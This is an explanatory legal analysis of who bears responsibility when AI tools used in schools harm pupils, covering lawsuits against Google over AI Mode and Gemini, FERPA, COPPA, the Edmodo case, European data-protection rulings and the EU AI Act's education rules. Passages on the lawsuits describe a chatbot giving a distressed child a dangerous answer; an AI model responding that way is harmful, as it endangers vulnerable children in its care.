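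José Antonio Bowen, a consultant and former college president, told Rogelberg that companies like Google seem to be streamlining and integrating AI, "surely reducing internal costs". If cost is the reason, Google saves money by not maintaining a separate version for schools, and schools have to do the extra supervision.

The fairest division is probably to hold the school responsible for how it supervises a tool it has turned on, and Google responsible for what the tool does in a conversation and for the missing switch. An administrator who turns on AI Mode can't make it respond better to a distressed child. Holding the school responsible for the whole loss would also leave many American families with little compensation, because immunity and damages caps limit what they can recover.

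### The Texas class action

On 1 December 2026 eight parents sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, on behalf of themselves, their 11 children and a proposed national class. They announced the case in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Some of the lawyers also represent Emma's family, but the plaintiffs in the two cases are asking for very different things.

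| | North Carolina family | Texas class action |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Emma, through her parents | Eight parents and 11 children from Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana |
| Defendants | Google LLC and Alphabet | Google LLC, Alphabet and DeepMind Technologies |
| Left out | The school, the district and the monitoring company | Schools and districts |
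| Main grounds | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, concealment, emotional distress, California's chatbot law | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, invasion of privacy, parents' constitutional rights, California's chatbot law, Texas consumer law |
| Focus | One girl's injury | A court order changing the products, with no damages |
| Google's public reply | It is reviewing the claims and says that AI Mode has safeguards | None by 2 December |

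The Texas parents want the court to order Google to end access to Gemini in its education products. Their 146-page complaint also lists 11 alternatives in case the court won't go that far, according to Faisal. One would turn Gemini off by default and require verifiable parental consent before anyone could turn it on. Another would give schools a separate off switch for the AI in Search, and a third would stop Google from making Search conditional on accepting AI.

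Each remedy would divide responsibility differently. If Google removed Gemini, there would be no question of who had turned it on. A separate switch would give schools a real choice, but also more of the blame if they chose badly. Requiring parental consent would help parents who pay attention, but Google could later cite their signatures. Parents who must consent so that their child can do her homework have little more choice than an administrator who must accept AI Mode to get Search.

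A class seeking only a court order has an easier task than one seeking money, because it doesn't have to prove each child's losses separately. But the parents must still show that their own children face a continuing risk. KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026) quotes one of them, from Berkeley, as saying that teachers have to "play Whack-a-Mole" when Google turns on new AI features. This account supports the claim that the risk continues, but it comes from one district.

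The constitutional claim looks like the hardest to win. The parents argue that Google has interfered with their right to direct their children's upbringing. They rely on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue those who violate their rights while acting with the authority of a state. Google is a private company. Courts sometimes treat a private company as acting for the state when officials have pressured it or worked closely with it, but the Texas parents instead say that Google pressured the public schools. A school district that required their children to use the software would be a more obvious defendant, but suing the districts would undercut the parents' argument that Google coerced the schools.

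### Districts, lawmakers and regulators

Rather than wait for better settings, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest districts, announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's covers children up to eighth grade. These moratoriums are hard to keep under the new policy, because a district that turns on Google Search for ordinary lessons also turns on AI Mode, which breaks the ban. Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) reports that students, teachers and parents protested outside Google's Chicago office on 11 November.

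On the day of the Texas lawsuit, dozens of members of Congress published a letter asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate whether Google was trying to "strong-arm schools" into using its AI. The signatories include the Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal. Chris Mufarrige, who leads the FTC's consumer protection work, told senators the same day that the agency took the issue "very, very seriously", but wouldn't say whether it had opened an investigation.

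The lawmakers' complaint resembles what antitrust law calls tying, in which a company with market power in one product requires customers to take a second product to get the first. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, so the harder question is whether Search and its AI features are one product or two. Google would say they are one. Schools that want Search without AI are evidence of separate demand, and the Los Angeles district has already removed one of the AI features while keeping the search engine.

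## Student data law: when a vendor may rely on the school's consent

Google's claim that schools choose its AI by turning on Search resembles an older argument about children's data. An education company collects the data under terms stating that the school has obtained any consent the law requires, though often nobody at the school has read those terms. Regulators have policed this practice for longer than any other attempt to pass responsibility to schools. The FTC first explained when a company may rely on a school's consent in 1999, and in 2023 it accused a vendor of breaking the law by leaving teachers to obtain consent.

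### FERPA binds the school

Two federal laws cover most student data in the United States, and they bind different parties. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive certain federal education funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*. FERPA lets parents see their child's records and generally forbids a school to disclose personal information from those records without a parent's consent.

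Schools could hardly use software if they needed signed consent for every tool, so they rely on FERPA's "school official" exception, which covers outside companies as well as staff. It is one of 16 exceptions in the law. In written testimony to a House committee, Cody Venzke called these exceptions narrow and stressed that they don't permit blanket disclosures. To qualify as a school official, a vendor must do work that the school would otherwise give to its own employees, and it must have a legitimate educational reason to see the records. The school must directly control how the vendor uses and keeps the records, and the vendor can't pass them on for its own purposes.

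An essay-marking tool can meet these conditions if the contract gives the school real control over the data. A free chatbot that one teacher signed up for probably can't meet them, because the vendor writes the terms and can change them at any time.

A vendor is mostly right to tell a school that complying with FERPA is the school's responsibility, but the school faces little risk of punishment. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that students can't sue under FERPA, and the Department of Education never used its main penalty, withdrawing federal money, in the law's first fifty years. The department can also make a school deny a company access to student records for at least five years if the company has improperly passed records on. A vendor has more reason to fear this ban than a school has to fear losing its funding.

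The law also predates most of the data that schools now produce. An essay is plainly an education record, but it is less clear whether a log of a student's clicks, or a risk score calculated from that log, is one. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) reports that the department plans to propose rules in September 2026 on what counts as an education record and what schools may disclose to vendors. The department announced a similar plan in 2024, and dates on federal rulemaking agendas often slip.

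### COPPA binds the company

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) places its duties on the company. A commercial website or app that targets children under 13, or knows that it collects their personal information, must first tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. It must also keep the data secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. COPPA doesn't protect the girl practising fractions, because she is thirteen, but it does protect a nine-year-old at her school who uses the same chatbot.

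In 1999 the FTC said that a school can consent as the parents' agent or act as an intermediary that passes the company's notice to parents and collects their answers.

The FTC has explained that a company can presume a school's authorisation rests on the parents' consent if the company has told the school what student information it collects, uses and discloses. The company can therefore comply with COPPA even if the school never asked any parents. However, a school can consent only to educational uses. For example, it can let a maths app record a child's answers but not use them to sell advertising.

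The FTC's guidance tells vendors not to write terms that make the school responsible for complying with COPPA, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Federal Trade Commission Updates to the COPPA FAQs*.

### What the 2025 rule changed

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. A company now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says disclosures for AI training or development, for advertising, or in exchange for payment are never integral.

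Companies must also name these third parties in their online notices, which should help schools find out which model a product uses. But the rule does not count a supplier as a third party if it only supports the service's internal operations and uses the data for nothing else. A vendor could argue that a model provider that only answers prompts fits this description, and leave the provider out of its notice.

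The rule left the position of schools unsettled. The FTC's 2024 proposal would have written the school's power to consent into the rule. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the proposal would also have required contracts between schools and vendors that gave schools control of the data. The FTC dropped both provisions because the Department of Education was planning to change FERPA and the two sets of rules might conflict. It said it would keep enforcing its existing guidance. PIPC's *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* calls this reason "a flimsy excuse" and argues that a possible future FERPA rule shouldn't stop the FTC from protecting children now.

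Schools can still consent for parents, as K-12 Dive reported, but under guidance that the FTC can revise more easily than a rule. The guidance also leaves some practical questions open, such as whether a vendor may use pupils' work to improve the product the school has chosen. The 2024 proposal would have allowed this within limits. A cautious vendor would now ask parents first or avoid this use.

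### Edmodo and the "solely responsible" clause

Edmodo ran an online platform where teachers set up virtual classrooms. Any teacher could open a free account without asking the school, and districts could buy a paid version. The company estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020. Edmodo collected their names and email addresses and used identifiers from their devices to show them advertisements in the free version.

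The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), filed for the FTC, describes how Edmodo handled consent. A teacher signing up saw small print stating that she accepted the terms of service, but she didn't have to open them. Near the bottom of the second page, a paragraph made her agree that she was "solely responsible for complying with COPPA" and would get written consent from every parent. The paragraph referred to links to a sample permission slip and more information about the law, but neither link existed.

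The complaint called the clause "nonsensical and misleading" because COPPA also requires things a teacher can't do, such as securing the company's data. Edmodo had neglected some of those duties itself. It kept children's data indefinitely until 2020, by which time it held about 36 million student accounts, only one million of them active.

According to the complaint, Edmodo couldn't rely on schools in either role the FTC allows. Schools hadn't validly consented as the parents' agents, because Edmodo never gave them proper notice of what it collected and because no school can consent to advertising. They hadn't worked as intermediaries either, because Edmodo hadn't explained that role to them and never checked whether parents had agreed. Some schools had even told parents that the platform carried no advertisements.

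In a second charge, the FTC alleged that handing COPPA duties to schools without adequate information was itself an unfair business practice, which harmed schools by wasting staff time and harmed children by exposing their data. The FTC said it had never before brought such a charge over a company's dealings with schools.

The parties settled. The Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) sets a $6 million penalty but suspends it because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company had left the American market in about September 2022, during the investigation. If it returned, it could no longer use schools as intermediaries. It could rely on a school's own consent only under a written agreement that limited use of the data to educational purposes and described what Edmodo collected. A named school employee would have to confirm that they had the authority to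 consent, and the data would have to stay under the school's "direct control", a phrase used in FERPA. The order defines direct control as the power to review a child's data, stop further collection and have the data deleted. Edmodo also had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had built with children's data collected without valid consent.

Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge has ruled on the unfairness charge, and the order binds only Edmodo. The order is still the best guide to what the FTC expects. Vendors may ask schools to help with consent as long as they explain the task properly and check the result, but the FTC holds the vendors responsible for complying with COPPA.

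An AI vendor could easily repeat Edmodo's mistake by copying OpenAI's parental-consent condition into its own terms and doing nothing else, because the resulting clause would be close to Edmodo's.

### Controllers and processors

EU and UK data protection law divides responsibility according to who makes the decisions. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller, on its instructions. School software contracts usually make the school the controller and the vendor its processor. The school then has to find a legal basis for using the data, tell families about it and answer their requests to see it.

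Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a contract doesn't determine who is a controller. A processor that decides for itself what to use the data for becomes a controller for that use, and two organisations that decide this together are joint controllers.

### Microsoft 365 Education in Austria

In August and September 2023 an Austrian father asked what data Microsoft held about his daughter, who used Microsoft 365 Education at school. Microsoft referred him to the school, which it said was the data controller. The school accepted responsibility only for her email, according to PPC Land's *Austrian regulator orders Microsoft to stop tracking school children*. CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students* reports that the school, the education ministry and Microsoft passed the request back and forth, and that none of them could explain what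 data had been collected.

The privacy group noyb took up the case and filed two complaints in June 2024. The Austrian data protection authority decided the first in October 2025. According to noyb, the authority found that Microsoft had violated the girl's right of access to her data and had used student data for its own purposes. Gulf News' *Austria finds Microsoft ‘illegally’ tracked students* reports that the authority ordered the company to give her that access. Much of the public account of the decision comes from noyb, which won the case.

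The authority held that the school and the ministry should also have told the family more, particularly about which data went to Microsoft. But it also found that Microsoft had not given the ministry full information, which made it practically impossible for local schools to meet their duty to inform families, according to noyb. The school could have admitted sooner that it didn't know, but it could not have supplied the missing information.

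The second decision, dated 21 January 2026, concerned tracking cookies on the girl's device. noyb (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's documentation, the cookies analysed user behaviour and served advertising. Neither the school nor the ministry said it had known about them. The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary. Microsoft could challenge both decisions in Austria's Federal Administrative Court. The company told AFP that it was reviewing the second decision and defended the product's compliance.

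### Chromebooks in Danish schools

The Danish case also began with a father, Jesper Graugaard, who in 2019 found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message on the site, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024).

The Danish Data Protection Agency started with Graugaard's municipality, Helsingør. In July 2022 it banned Chromebooks and Google's Workspace software in the town's schools, and that August it reviewed the ban and upheld it. Helsingør's data processing agreement with Google formally made the municipality the controller, but Google had not made clear how it used pupils' data for its own purposes, as Kjølbye (2022) explained in *Understanding the Danish Chromebook-case*. According to ComplyCloud, the agency soon suspended the ban and instead ordered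 Helsingør to assess and reduce the risks.

In January 2024 Denmark's data protection agency extended the case to 53 municipalities. They could send Google pupils' data to provide and secure the service, handle communication and meet legal obligations, but not to improve Google's products. Digital Watch's *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google* lists three remedies the municipalities could choose from. They could stop those transfers, find a legal basis for them or make sure that Google stopped using the data in this way. They had until 1 March to present a plan and until 1 August to comply.

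The Danish agency's orders bound the municipalities, although TechSpot's *Denmark authorities want schools to stop sending student data to Google* described the result as a prohibition on Google. The settings of the product the municipalities had bought may not have let them block the forbidden transfers, so full compliance might have meant giving up the laptops. A municipality that disagreed would have had to go to court, because Denmark has no higher administrative body that hears appeals against the agency.

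Directing the orders at the buyers may have been an effective way to put pressure on Google, though it looks harsh on a small town, because 53 municipalities that must all change their contract by the same date have far more bargaining power than one school. The orders also follow from the controller's role, since a school that can't explain what its supplier does with children's data shouldn't be sending it. Iceland's regulator went further and fined the municipality of Reykjanesbær €16,590 for its use of Google Workspace for Education, according to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA*.

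Regulators in Austria, Denmark and Iceland all examined what the supplier did with the data, but they issued orders to different parties. Austria's regulator ordered Microsoft to answer for its own decisions, while the Danish and Icelandic regulators held public bodies responsible for choosing the product and failing to control it.

### When a model provider keeps students' prompts

Suppose a vendor sells a writing tutor for pupils aged nine to fourteen. Its contract makes the school the controller and the vendor the processor, and requires the vendor to use the data only for teaching. The vendor sends each prompt to a model provider, which keeps a copy. The legal result depends mostly on why the provider keeps the copy.

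| Provider's purpose | COPPA, for children under 13 | FERPA | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer the pupil, then delete | The school can authorise it | Fits the school official exception if the school keeps control | The provider is a processor working under the vendor |
| To detect abuse of its service, for up to 30 days | Probably allowed as security | Probably allowed if the school's contract covers it | Open to argument, and stronger for the provider if the school has agreed to the purpose and the period |
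| To train its own models | Needs separate consent from each parent, which the school can't give | Outside the exception | The provider is a controller, and handing over the data needs a legal basis |

The last row matters most because some model providers train on whatever developers send through their free services. A vendor that builds its prototype on such a service and forgets to move to a paid account could put a whole school's essays into a training set. Under COPPA the vendor would be at fault, and a contract clause saying that the school had obtained all necessary consents wouldn't protect it. In Europe the vendor would become a controller by going beyond the school's instructions, and the model provider would be a controller too.

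The school would also bear some responsibility. In October 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised at Denmark's request that a controller should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. A European school should therefore be able to name the model provider behind its writing tutor. An American school has no such general duty, but it can add a clause to its data agreement requiring the vendor to name the model provider.

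A vendor can reduce the problem by replacing pupils' names with codes before sending the prompts, but this does not solve it, because a pupil may type her name, her school and her brother's illness into the essay. These laws do not cover truly anonymous text, but children's writing seldom meets that standard.

### Where data law stops helping

In the Edmodo, Microsoft and Danish schools cases, regulators gave little weight to contract labels when they could see who made the decision. Data law, however, mainly covers how organisations collect, use and share information. If the chatbot gives the distressed girl a dangerous answer, the vendor, the model provider and the school may all have handled her message lawfully. COPPA would not apply to her, and it regulates a company's data practices, not what its chatbot tells a child. FERPA lets parents ask a school to correct an inaccurate record,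 but it doesn't let them contest the judgement behind a grade.

European law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be such a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that calculates a cheating or placement score might be making the decision if schools follow the score almost automatically. No ruling has yet confirmed this for schools, and the rule probably would not apply if a teacher really reviews each case.

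The laws also differ in whom a family can sue for compensation. Only regulators can enforce COPPA and FERPA, although some families bring claims over data under state law. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by a violation can claim compensation, including for distress. They can recover the full amount from any controller or processor that shares responsibility, which must then seek the others' shares itself. A family doesn't have to work out how responsibility is divided among the school, vendor and model provider, but it must show that a violation of data law caused the harm.

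In an injury case, data law may be most useful for getting evidence, such as the chat transcripts that Emma's parents say Google withheld. A European family could demand such records from whoever controls them, as the Austrian father did, although his request took more than two years and a regulator's order. American parents can ask the school for any transcripts that a vendor keeps on its behalf, because FERPA gives them a right to inspect education records. Parents have to ask before the vendor deletes the transcripts, which the same privacy rules encourage it to do.

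## Which school AI tools are high-risk, and who must do what

Data law governs what organisations do with a child's information, but not how well their software marks her essay or answers her questions. The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself and sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a school tool is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use that its provider under the AI Act, usually the vendor, describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation.

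The vendor classifies its own product before selling it. National authorities can check the result, and can fine a vendor that misclassified a product to avoid the rules. Most of the detail on schools comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. It apparently had not adopted one by early December.

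### The four uses in education

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has four entries for education. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Use in Annex III | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Software that evaluates university applications or allocates pupils to schools | A university chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
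| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that marks work counting towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the learner uses |
| Assessing the appropriate level of education | A placement tool that recommends a beginner or advanced class | Course suggestions that help a student choose for herself |
| Monitoring behaviour during tests | Software that watches students in an online exam | Plagiarism checks on homework; cameras that look for bullying in corridors |

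"Education" covers everything from nursery to adult learning, in public and private institutions, online or in person.

A vendor can't take a tool off the high-risk list by promising that a teacher will approve every result. The European Commission explains that human involvement does not change what a system is for. Oversight by a competent person is one of the duties that apply to high-risk tools, so providing it can't exempt a tool from those duties.

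The last row of the table leaves out some tools that can seriously harm students. If a university runs an AI-writing detector on final dissertations, a false result could end a student's degree, but the entry on tests doesn't cover the detector because nobody supervised the writing. The entry does cover software that watches students during a short class test, if the test counts towards a grade. A student's lawyer could argue that a detector whose score leads to a mark of zero is evaluating a learning outcome, but the draft doesn't discuss that argument. The education entries probably also wouldn't cover gun-detection cameras like those in Baltimore County.

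### The exemption for minor tasks

A tool on the list can still avoid the strict duties under Article 6(3) of the Act if it does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given
- improving finished human work, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous questions
- spotting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher who suddenly marks one group more harshly, as long as a person properly reviews what it finds
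- preparing for an assessment, such as indexing and translating application documents

The exemption never covers a tool that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. The Commission expects that education tools on the list will often do this. A vendor that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the product in an EU database, where a school can look it up before buying.

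Under the draft's narrow reading of "preparing", a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of one student's case is already part of the decision. A vendor also cannot split a marking tool into three small programs and claim the exemption for each, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influences the mark. Anthropic's usage policy is looser than the draft because it exempts analysis that comes before a recommendation.

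One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with this. A human invigilator in an online test notices a student looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses her typing and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The European Commission would exempt this system on the grounds that it improves a completed human activity. But the invigilator had only a suspicion, so no decision was complete, and evaluating one student's behaviour from her data looks like profiling. If the final version keeps the example, a vendor might avoid the strict duties by making its cheating software wait until a person clicks "check".

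### The ban on inferring emotions

The Act bans some uses of AI, including inferring emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on inferring emotions took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. A camera system that reads pupils' faces to score their attentiveness is therefore illegal in an EU school, however accurate it is.

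The Commission reads the ban as applying to biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture, voice or typing rhythm. Its draft says that analysing an article's typed text to define its tone does not use biometric data. The same reasoning should cover a child's chat messages. Software that flags "I don't see the point of being here any more" because of the words would then fall outside the ban and would not need the safety exception.

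A system that infers distress from a pupil's face or voice needs the exception to the ban. The Commission interprets that exception strictly in its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices and says that a system for detecting depression in schools would remain illegal. Even a system that qualifies will normally be high-risk, under a separate entry in Annex III for emotion recognition.

### Five common tools

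| Tool | Likely classification under the draft | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam proctoring | High-risk, as monitoring during tests | Inferring nervousness from students' faces would probably make it illegal |
| Final-grade marking | High-risk, even if a teacher approves each mark | Only adding up marks that a teacher has already given would exempt it |
| Practice feedback | Not high-risk | A report that teachers use when they set grades would make it high-risk |
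| Homework chatbot | Not high-risk, but the pupil must know that it is AI | Using it to grade pupils or place them in a level would make it high-risk |
| Self-harm monitor | Not high-risk if it analyses only the words | Reading faces, voices or typing rhythm would make it high-risk or illegal |

The practice-feedback row is the easiest for a vendor to get wrong. In the draft, a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback becomes high-risk because it also writes an end-of-unit report with grades, which the teacher uses to decide the final mark. A vendor could add such a report in a routine update and change the product's legal category.

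General chatbots raise a different problem because their makers often advertise them for almost anything. If the maker doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat them as part of the product's purpose, especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee. Excluding exam grading in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing shows teachers grading exams with the chatbot. This test is stricter than the one courts would apply to most contract exclusions, and it is sensible because teachers see the marketing and seldom read the terms.

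### Why a tutor can fall outside the strict rules

On the Commission's reading, the chatbot the girl used to practise fractions is not high-risk, because it doesn't grade her, assign her to a class or monitor her during tests. The Act therefore doesn't require its vendor to run a risk management process, test how the chatbot answers a suicidal child, keep logs or report the case if she is harmed.

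The lawmakers behind the Act were mainly concerned about decisions that shape a person's education and later livelihood. A biased admissions tool can shut thousands of applicants out of a profession, and most of them would never know why. An AI maths tutor makes no such decisions. Extending the full duties to every learning app would also burden small vendors whose products do little harm, such as a spelling game or a text-to-speech tool for dyslexic pupils. That is a good reason to exempt a spelling game, but a much weaker reason to exempt a chatbot that children talk to alone at night.

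The Commission's draft may also read the high-risk category too narrowly for adaptive tutors. The Annex III entry on learning outcomes includes outcomes used to "steer the learning process", as Eduverse's copy shows. An adaptive maths tutor does this when it marks an answer and picks the next exercise. The Commission limits the entry to evaluations that feed into a grade or a similar decision, and says that adaptive tutors generally support learning without deciding anyone's path. A court could read the wording more literally, so a vendor that relies on the draft takes some legal risk.

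Other parts of the Act still apply to a tutor. It bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot designed to make children emotionally dependent, but probably not one that only gives a bad answer.

The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add entries within the existing areas, including education, if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The criteria include harm that has already happened, how far people depend on the system, and whether they are vulnerable because of their age. Chatbots that hold open-ended conversations with pupils seem to fit these criteria.

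### What the vendor and the school must each do

For a high-risk tool, the Act divides duties between the AI Act provider and the deployer. These are usually the vendor and the school, though either can end up with the other's role. The table is based on the Act itself.

| Task | AI Act provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, usually the school |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Manage risks throughout the product's life, including foreseeable misuse and effects on under-18s | Assess the impact on people's fundamental rights before first use, if it provides a public service |
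| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing, and check them for bias | Make sure that the data it enters are relevant and representative |
| Documentation | Keep technical documentation and write clear instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do this |
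| Monitoring | Track how the product performs after sale and correct faults | Watch the tool in use; if it seems to pose a risk, stop using it and tell the vendor and the authority |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it holds for at least six months | Keep the logs it holds for at least six months |
| Informing people | Tell the school how accurate the tool is and where it fails | Tell students that the tool makes or helps to make decisions about them |
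| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the authority | Tell the vendor immediately, then the authority |

If a school assigns a teacher to oversee the tool but leaves her too little time to read the essays, it has hardly given her the support the Act requires. The vendor would be at fault if the product showed a score without reasons, or made overriding a mark much slower than accepting it. An authority could hold either of them to account for its own failure without deciding which one caused the wrong mark.

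The rights impact assessment applies to public schools and to private schools that provide a public service. The school must describe how it will use the tool, who could be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the tool, and how people can complain. It therefore has to decide who handles complaints before one arrives. A 2026 amendment lets schools reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to supply a template questionnaire. These changes will save time, but a school can fill in a template without much thought.

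Under the Act, vendors of education tools check their own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect the product first. Technical standards should eventually show them how to comply, since the law presumes that a system built to the official standards complies, but these standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

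A vendor that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a state school might not be fined for a breach. The Act also gives students no right to compensation. A student can complain to the national authority. If a decision based on a high-risk tool's output significantly affects her, she can also ask the school to explain the tool's role. That explanation may be useful evidence if she sues under another law.

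### Telling students that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of systems that talk directly to people, such as the homework chatbot, to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. According to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026), the Commission published guidelines on these transparency rules on 20 July. They aim to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026).

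A seven-year-old may not realise that a chatbot is a machine, even if an adult would, so a vendor should tell young children plainly and more than once. But this duty to disclose does not cover the quality of the chatbot's answers, so it would probably not have helped the girl practising fractions, who presumably knew that she was typing to a machine.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts. So if a placement tool systematically puts bilingual children in lower classes, the vendor may have to report it even if nobody is physically hurt.

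Under the AI Act, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. A school that identifies an incident must tell the vendor immediately and then the authorities.

These reports are compulsory only for high-risk systems. If a pupil died after a conversation with an ordinary tutoring chatbot, this rule would not require the vendor to tell anyone. The model provider might have to report the death, because the leading chatbots run on general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", and providers of such models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. But a provider that keeps no record of the conversation, as under zero data retention, would probably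 learn of the death from the vendor or news reports.

The 2026 amendment also changes who receives incident reports. If one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises that company and receives its reports. The same applies to AI inside a very large search engine, so the AI Office would supervise Google's AI Mode. A school that uses the product still answers to its national authority. After an incident, one regulator could examine Google while another examines the school, and each would have only part of the evidence unless they cooperated, as the amendment requires.

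### What applies now and what comes later

The strict duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including inferring emotions in schools; a duty to train staff who use AI | In force, though the Omnibus has softened the training duty |
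| 2 August 2025 | Duties on companies that make general-purpose models | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent | Just in force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the four education uses | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |
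| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Unchanged |

The training duty originally required schools and vendors to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the amended text, they must take measures to support that knowledge but needn't guarantee any particular level. A short course is probably enough for a school, although a teacher who oversees a high-risk tool will need proper training from December 2027.

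The incident-reporting rule was not itself postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027. Vendors of school tools therefore probably have nothing to report under it before then. A European student treated unfairly by a marking tool today has to rely on data protection law, discrimination law and the school's own appeals process.

Many products will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council made clear that this exception covers a whole type and model of system, so a vendor that sells one copy of its marking tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same version to private schools for years. For tools intended for public authorities, which should include most state schools, the exception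 ends in August 2030.

Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a substantial modification as the trigger for losing the exemption. Replacing the language model inside a marking tool could well count, but this isn't stated in the amendment. A vendor might keep an outdated model to stay exempt. A school signing a contract before the deadline can require the vendor to meet the high-risk duties from an agreed date, whether or not the exemption applies.

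### Colorado's version

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law that split duties in a similar way. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, called the company that makes or substantially modifies a system the "developer" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Developers had to document their systems' uses and known risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, tell people about its use, and offer an appeal against an unfavourable decision.

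The law defined high-risk by a system's part in a decision more than by its maker's stated purpose. A system counted if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential" decision, including one about enrolment or opportunities in education. A college that used a general chatbot to rank applicants would therefore have found it harder to argue that the chatbot was never meant for admissions.

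Those duties never took effect. Colorado postponed them from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Developers must still give deployers information about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use automated technology for important decisions. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the technology's role and let the person correct wrong data and request human review.

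If software rejects a student for a course, the new Colorado law would help her more than most other state laws would, but she could not sue under it because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law would not help a student harmed by a tutoring chatbot, since the chatbot made no decision about her.

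## When a school or vendor becomes the AI Act provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation can become the provider of an AI system it didn't build if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Colorado's 2024 law similarly treated a company that substantially modified an AI system as its developer, even if another company had built it.

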